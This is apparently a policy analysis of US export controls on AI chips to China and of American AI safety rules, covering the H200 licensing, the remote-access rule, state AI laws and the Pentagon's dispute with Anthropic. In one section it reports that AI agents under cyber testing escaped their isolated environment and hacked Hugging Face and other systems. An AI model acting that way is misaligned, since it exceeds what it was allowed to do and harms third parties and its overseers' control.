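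BIS wanted to keep China from getting high-end chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies need to develop frontier AI for military or civilian use. The two aims are hard to separate because the same chips can train both military and civilian models.

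Nvidia responded in 2022 by redesigning its chips for China to fit within the limits. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to catch the redesigned chips. It also required a license to export chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the processing power of its H100 but enough fast memory to run trained models well. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) applies this figure to the more powerful H200, but it must refer to the H20, because Nvidia could not yet sell the H200 to China.

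In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, this time in return for 25 per cent of the sales revenue. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory.

BIS wrote the new policy into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Officials had until then reviewed applications to sell such chips under a "presumption of denial", which meant that they would normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. It set a performance ceiling that admits the H200 and the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Exporters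 also have to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
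- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre in another country, officials still apply a presumption of denial. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence more easily for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

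### Strategic, commercial and bargaining motives

The administration defended the H200 decision on strategic grounds. In the January rule, BIS called the change necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI but barely explained how selling chips to China would produce those benefits. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had argued more fully that selling American chips to China would strengthen American technology worldwide. Other supporters said strict licensing could protect security without losing the market to Chinese chipmakers.

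This argument works best if each American chip replaces a Chinese one. But Chinese companies cannot make nearly enough AI chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If that is roughly right, Huawei could probably sell everything it makes even with imports, and an imported H200 would mostly add to China's computing power. Imports might still keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, which is a real advantage but takes longer to have an effect.

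The commercial motive is easier to document. Huang lobbied Trump personally, and the government demanded a share of the sales. That share does not reduce the risk of selling the chips to China, so a purely strategic policy would not have needed it. But a government could want both the revenue and the strategic benefit.

China's control of critical minerals gave Washington a third motive. In October 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in their trade war. Besides lowering tariffs, they reached an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China steadily supplied critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. In September 2026 they extended the truce until 10 January 2027.

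Bargaining explains the truce better than it explains the decision to allow H200 sales. In the truce, Washington promised to hold off new restrictions but did not have to loosen old ones, and there is no public sign that China gave anything specific for the H200. The H20 is an intermediate case. When the administration allowed its sale to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, but the later revenue share was a commercial demand.

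A promise not to add restrictions can also make earlier relaxations harder to reverse. If the United States banned H200 exports to China again, Beijing could treat the ban as a new restriction and withhold minerals, even though the United States would only be returning to its 2025 policy.

### Why so few of the approved chips arrived

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licence figures for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had requested permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 per cent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

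Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about 150,000 chips, counting purchases by their subsidiaries. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy almost 100,000 and Alibaba 75,000. These figures come from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) and the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, which adds 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Chinese approvals came to more than six times the computing power that Washington let either G42 or Humain buy in November 2025, based on CSIS's conversion of the Gulf licences into H100s.

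*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero. In November it said it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which suggests it delivered some after May, though it did not say how many. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

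Part of the gap comes from counting permissions as orders. The 3.4 million figure may overstate demand, as the licence totals for China did in 1985, because Nvidia and AMD could both apply to supply a customer that needed only one of them. The conditions in the January rule also take time to meet, and American officials could approve an order even if the buyer was not ready to pay for it.

Beijing's reluctance probably mattered more. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. The Chinese government wants domestic chipmakers to have customers, and has reason to fear depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as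 Washington did with the H20.

Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips more than their government did, given how many they sought. They could also rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, which let them use chips more advanced than the H200 without importing any.

### How Chinese companies rented what they could not buy

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal blog post in the National Law Review, explains why. The October 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" based in China did not expressly mention renting out computing power, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier treated as outside its rules. Operators could therefore install the chips in Malaysia and sell time on them to Chinese companies,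 apparently within the law.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Rimjhim Singh reports the estimate, citing Nikkei Asia, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. She also cites Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. His claim does not establish whether the companies rented the chips legally or smuggled them.

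Renting chips is less useful to China than owning them, because the operator can end the service and American officials can pressure the operator. But a company needs the computing power for only a few months to train a model, and it keeps the finished model even if the service is later cut off.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against large-scale renting of AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits other parts of the government, the Treasury and the National Security Council, with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that agencies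 disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP measures how much calculation a chip can do, and for one H100 it works out as follows:

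1. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. An H100 can do this about 495 trillion times a second with numbers 16 bits long.
2. Each of these steps counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which makes about 989 trillion operations a second.
3. Multiplying 989 by the length of the numbers, 16 bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800.
4. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 758 chips.

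The third step adjusts for chips working faster with shorter numbers. An H100 does twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so its score stays the same. The result matches TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The B200, a standard Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, so roughly 330 would reach the limit.

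The limit is low for training a large model. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s, to train the V3 model it released in December 2024. The limit also applies to the combined total for data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company could perhaps stay below it by renting from several unconnected sites. It could run finished models that way, but it would struggle to train one large model across the sites. This fits the rule's stated aim of making it harder for such companies "to train advanced SI models", quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

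The licence requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Europe takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, it needs a licence. Suppliers must find out who owns and controls the data centre's customers, and if the operator will not provide that information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence.

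BIS will review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, but it has not said how it will decide. It also exempted computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. However, the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that another part of the BIS document indicates these services will need a licence after 90 days.

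The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it lists as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies can still ship chips to their own data centres there without a licence if the exporter reports each transaction monthly. Around 40 countries already faced a general licence requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Washington may also use import restrictions to punish governments that tolerate evasion.

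In the same document, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had not been enforcing. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS kept a worldwide rule that lets it control some chips made abroad with American technology. It therefore replaced a system covering the whole world with restrictions on China's main routes around the controls.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clear authority over rented computing power, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. It now claims that the 2023 rule already covered data centres whose only or main remote user was a Chinese company. If so, some operators broke the law for three years while BIS did not enforce it. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and a company facing penalties for past rentals would have good reason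 to challenge them.

### How the Megaspeed affair moved policy

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

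The case had little visible effect on policy until 29 October 2026. That day the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. The two are not related. China rejects the allegation, and NPR had not verified it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

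Four days after the resignation, BIS announced the remote access rule. Mast released the licensing records later that week. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The department had investigated Megaspeed for about two years without listing it.

The affair most likely sped up decisions officials were already considering. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long awaited and suggested it could help the department answer its critics. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November elections and promised to investigate chip sales, which gave officials another reason to act before the new Congress met in January.

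Trump did not seem to have changed his mind. He called Huang's downfall "such a tragedy" and Alice Huang "a businesswoman who bought chips". But The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that his administration issued the rule on the day he left for Asia to meet Xi. The truce had failed to prevent a major new restriction, and China threatened countermeasures.

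Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained to Beijing that China was delivering rare earths under their deal too slowly and in smaller amounts than expected. His department helped write the rule, so the administration may have wanted it partly as leverage in those talks, although nobody has shown this.

### From the Gain AI Act to three new bills

A year before the scandal, Nvidia, with White House support, defeated a much milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have put American customers ahead of buyers in China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate had passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they wanted first claim on scarce chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Nvidia replied that it did not intend to deprive American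 customers, and Huang called the bill "even more detrimental" than the Diffusion Rule.

BIS then adopted much of the same idea in its January 2026 rule, which required exporters to certify that H200 sales to China would not delay American orders. But because the requirement is an agency rule, the administration can remove it whenever it chooses.

The three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the next defence act go further.

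| Bill | Main effect | What changed during negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access | The White House added provisions on overseas data centres; a version circulating in November would have made the ban permanent |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia and AMD sought changes |
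| Match Act | Tells officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment for China, then impose American controls on foreign companies | Companies will need permission to service restricted machines in China; an earlier version banned it |

All three were already in the Senate's defence bill before Huang resigned, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The scandal improved their chances of surviving negotiations with the House, where the Gain AI Act had failed. Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, saw a clear increase in momentum, as the Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports.

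The Match Act would partly replace the veto over allied sales that Washington lost when CoCom ended. It would affect Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. Reagan's similar attempt to block allied sales for the Soviet gas pipeline failed, although American companies now have a much stronger hold on parts of the chip industry.

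As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not published the final text of the defence act. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

### What the industry objects to

Nvidia and AMD argue that broad restrictions will push China to develop its own chips faster while American companies lose the Chinese market, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The first claim is plausible, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to look elsewhere. But China kept promoting domestic chips after Washington offered the H200, and DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. American sales might slow this shift, but events in 2026 suggest they would not stop it.

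The loss of sales is harder to dismiss, though Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. The restrictions on renting chips could hurt it more, because data centres that serve Chinese customers buy its most advanced products. In July Nvidia warned that a remote access bill could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

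Nvidia and an industry group also objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, with Huang about to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software for locating chips. The announcement weakens the objection about feasibility, but it does not show that the software would work against a smuggler trying to defeat it or suit every buyer in allied countries.

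Supporters of the president's discretion argue on broadly constitutional grounds that Congress should not take export decisions away from him. The activist Laura Loomer made a partisan version of this argument in January, warning that a Democratic House could use the AI Overwatch Act to approve sales that Trump wanted to block. Mast, who sponsored the bill, dismissed her criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". Her worry had little basis in the bill, which would let Congress stop licences that officials proposed to grant, although a later Congress could repeal any ban that this one passes.

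When Mast published the licence figures, Nvidia replied that the approvals had come with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Critics doubt that the conditions were strict enough. The New York Times found that some of the approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military, and Mast accused Nvidia of proposing to rely on possible smuggling fronts. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on the list does not prove that a company would give its chips to the armed forces, but officials had few ways to check once the chips were inside China.

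### Which relaxations Washington has reversed

| Relaxation | Position on 4 December 2026 | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| H20 readmitted in July 2025 | Companies can still apply for licences | No |
| H200 allowed from December 2025 | Case-by-case licensing continues, though Nvidia has stopped shipping | No |
| Renting abroad tolerated after 2023 | Suppliers need a licence when data centres exceed the limit | Partly |
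| Diffusion Rule's limits abandoned in May 2025 | BIS has repealed the rule but requires licences for five of the countries it covered | Partly, for those five |

Katten confirms that the November rule left the licensing route for the H200 open, and the AI Overwatch Act would not close it either.

Washington restricted renting first, largely because the Megaspeed scandal had drawn attention to diversion and remote access in Southeast Asia, where the company operated. The H200 sales were legal, Trump had approved them himself, and almost no chips were being shipped. Banning the sales again would have done little for security right away and might have provoked Beijing further before the truce expired.

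The government left the relaxed rules on H200 sales to China in place, though Nvidia was earning almost nothing from them, and restricted a rental trade that mattered much more to Nvidia's sales. This does not fit the idea that rules return most easily where companies have little to lose. Public alarm about Megaspeed seems to have outweighed Nvidia's influence, at least for a few weeks.

BIS could stop H200 sales to China without waiting for Congress, as it did with H20 sales in April 2025. It could also allow them again just as quickly, and the H20 ban lasted only about three months.

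## American rules on AI developers and military AI during the race with China

While officials in Washington argued over which foreign buyers could have AI chips, they also decided how closely to supervise their own AI developers and armed forces. Looser testing duties don't directly benefit any foreign partner, so these domestic rules show more clearly how fear of a rival alone affects safety policy. Since January 2025 the federal government has repealed its main safety duties for AI developers and tried to stop states from imposing others, often citing a race with China. Several states have passed safety laws anyway, and in November 2026 Trump said he could accept some "guardrails".

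### Why Trump repealed the Biden order

In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government. They had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected model weights and share the results of safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation in 2024 that would have required these reports every quarter, but never finished it. The requirement therefore still depended on Biden's order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

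Three days later Trump signed a replacement order. He wrote that he was revoking policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" so that the United States could keep its global leadership. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

Rivalry with China was probably not the only motive for the repeal. The replacement order did not name China, and the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, partly on the grounds that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump also repealed the order a week before a new model from DeepSeek alarmed American investors, so he was not responding to their alarm.

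Trump later made the argument about China much more openly. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that his officials were wary of undercutting the American lead and that Trump was reluctant to impede hundreds of billions of dollars in technology investment. Both motives lead to the same policy, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

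### The campaign against state AI laws

After the federal duties ended, the states became the main source of new binding rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that measure from the bill, and an attempt to add a similar one to the annual defence act failed in December.

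Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". As Lautier explains in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, the order directs the Justice Department to sue over AI laws in states such as California, and David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

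This is the clearest case of a president using rivalry to justify removing conduct rules. But companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to want them removed, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. The order was also weaker than it looked, because a president cannot repeal state laws. Trump needed a court or Congress to remove those laws, and Congress had already refused twice.

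### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also set rules for themselves, and Anthropic had one of the strictest. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. A new version, effective from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

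Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His reasoning closely resembles the 2013 racing model, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. However, Anthropic's nearest competitors were American companies, especially OpenAI and Google. The change is therefore better evidence for the effects of commercial competition than of competition with China, although Anthropic worries about both.

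A company that will not stop alone may still agree to stop if its rivals have to. In September, Amodei argued that the most effective way to slow development was to regulate every American frontier developer, because regulation would bind even those unwilling to cooperate. Concern that others would not stop had also been Anthropic's reason for abandoning its own rule. The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that his company was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would too.

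### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The latest revision dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

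Under the text in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a new autonomous weapon normally has to pass through these stages:

1. Before formal development begins, the Pentagon's senior officials for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project.
2. Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts to it, and show that it works as commanders expect.
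3. Before troops receive the weapon, the officials for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again.
4. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive this senior review, though not the legal review.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that cyber weapons are also exempt.

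CSIS notes that the directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", though it is often described as a ban on weapons without one. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. He added that it did not cover early scientific work, which then included the most advanced autonomous projects. The directive also does not apply outside the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that this left out the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

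### Whether the directive still stands

The directive remained in place through Trump's first year and a half back in office. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treated it as current policy in July 2026, with an update pending. But other military policy had begun to move towards greater autonomy.

In April 2026 the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require fully autonomous systems. The chapter also describes serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide those guidelines.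 The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Trump then issued a memorandum in June that told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI, according to Edwards in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). The new memorandum still included some safeguards. It called for AI systems to be reliable and controllable and banned their use for unlawful surveillance.

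So far this is mostly preparation for relaxing the rules. The doctrine describes what the armed forces might do, and the directive's reviews still apply. But the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels" of judgment, so officials could accept much less human involvement by interpreting the phrase more loosely.

Some senators want to make that harder. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defence act that would put the directive's principle and review process into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements:

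- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it fails.
- The system must keep records of the targets it selected and the logic it used.
- The Pentagon must track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central database.
- Nobody may use AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The text closely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and would create a command for them. These senators saw competition as compatible with stricter rules, perhaps because a commander has little use for a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Enforcing the rules would still require staff, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

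Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes both chambers' versions of the act as efforts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy, but finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. If negotiators drop the autonomous weapons rules, Reed will soon be able to try again. He is in line to chair the Senate committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

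### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", which could include autonomous weapons, since its directive allows them if they pass the required reviews.

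National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and cited an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

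Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The results differed because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently:

| Court and date | Question under the statute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, 27 August | Could an "adversary" sabotage or subvert the product? | For Anthropic, because enforcing contract terms in good faith does not make a company an adversary |
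| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September | Could "any person" sabotage or otherwise manipulate it? | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks |

The majority of the federal court in Washington saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They ruled that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

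Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

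The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier decide how it used AI, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of competition with China. The judges ruled on whether Anthropic might make Claude refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised, which could worry even a military with no close rival. Anthropic's supporters also appealed to competition. Former officials and others who asked for a rehearing, including Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, claimed in their filings that the company's position strengthened America's edge in AI (Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026)).

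If the ruling stands, companies that want defence contracts will find it risky to set their own limits. More will then depend on the government's rules, but the Senate draft would cover only part of what Anthropic wanted. It permits autonomous weapons under human supervision, and the Arms Control Association notes that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democrats' proposals.

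### New duties from the states

California enacted its law on frontier AI in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI rules. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

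New York's governor signed a similar law that December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law.

California's law comes closest to reversing Trump's January 2025 repeal, though the federal reporting requirement has not been restored. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden used, and requires many of the same companies to disclose how they manage risk. But the information goes to the public and to state officials, who lack the federal government's intelligence agencies and classified knowledge.

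The states could act because Washington does not control them the way it controls its own agencies. Their governments answer to voters who worry about AI, and they do not conduct foreign policy, so warnings about China persuade them less. The most important developers are based in California and want to sell there, so a threat to move elsewhere is less convincing.

### What the White House accord added

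In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal.

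On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that believes it is losing the race can abandon the accord, much as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

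### What Trump meant by "guardrails"

In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, five days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trump said he did not "mind guardrails" and was ready to work with Democrats on them. He added that he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). According to Lautier, he also suggested that the Justice Department could manage the risk and recalled telling the head of a large AI company to be ready to go to prison.

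This was a smaller change than the headlines implied. Two months earlier in Ireland, Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI but also said "we can put guardrails". His offer to work with Democrats was new, and he would need their votes from January to pass any legislation. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### Improved relations, rogue agents or voters

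| Date | Event | Effect on American conduct rules |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | California and New York enact their laws | New state duties |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce | None apparent |
| May 2026 | Trump discusses AI safeguards with Xi in Beijing | A planned signing of an AI order slips |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on AI cybersecurity | Few real obligations |
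| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No immediate federal duty |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | A communication channel but no limits on developers |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promises |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win Congress | Plans for bills and investigations |
| 8 November 2026 | Trump says he does not mind guardrails | No new rule by early December |

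Better relations with China explain very little of this. If fear of China had been the main obstacle to regulation, the September summit should have made rules easier to accept, but Trump announced beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In May, after returning from talks about safeguards in Beijing, he had mainly told reporters that Xi acknowledged how well America was doing, as Guldogan reported in *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi* (2026). The two governments later reached an understanding on human control of AI, but it did not require developers in either country to test their systems.

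The agent attacks probably had a larger effect. They gave companies a reason to ask for common rules and officials a reason to be seen acting, and the accord followed within 11 weeks. But Trump kept dismissing the danger for most of that time, and on 21 September he was still posting that whoever wins AI wins. The attacks also could not have caused the California and New York laws, which came months earlier.

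Voters are the most likely reason for the change in tone in November. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The attacks may have contributed to that result, although many voters were angry about data centres for other reasons. An exit poll cannot show how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

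Public pressure has not yet produced a federal rule. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, but its founders also promise to protect American leadership. Trump could veto any bill he thought threatened that leadership, and Democrats lack the votes to override him.

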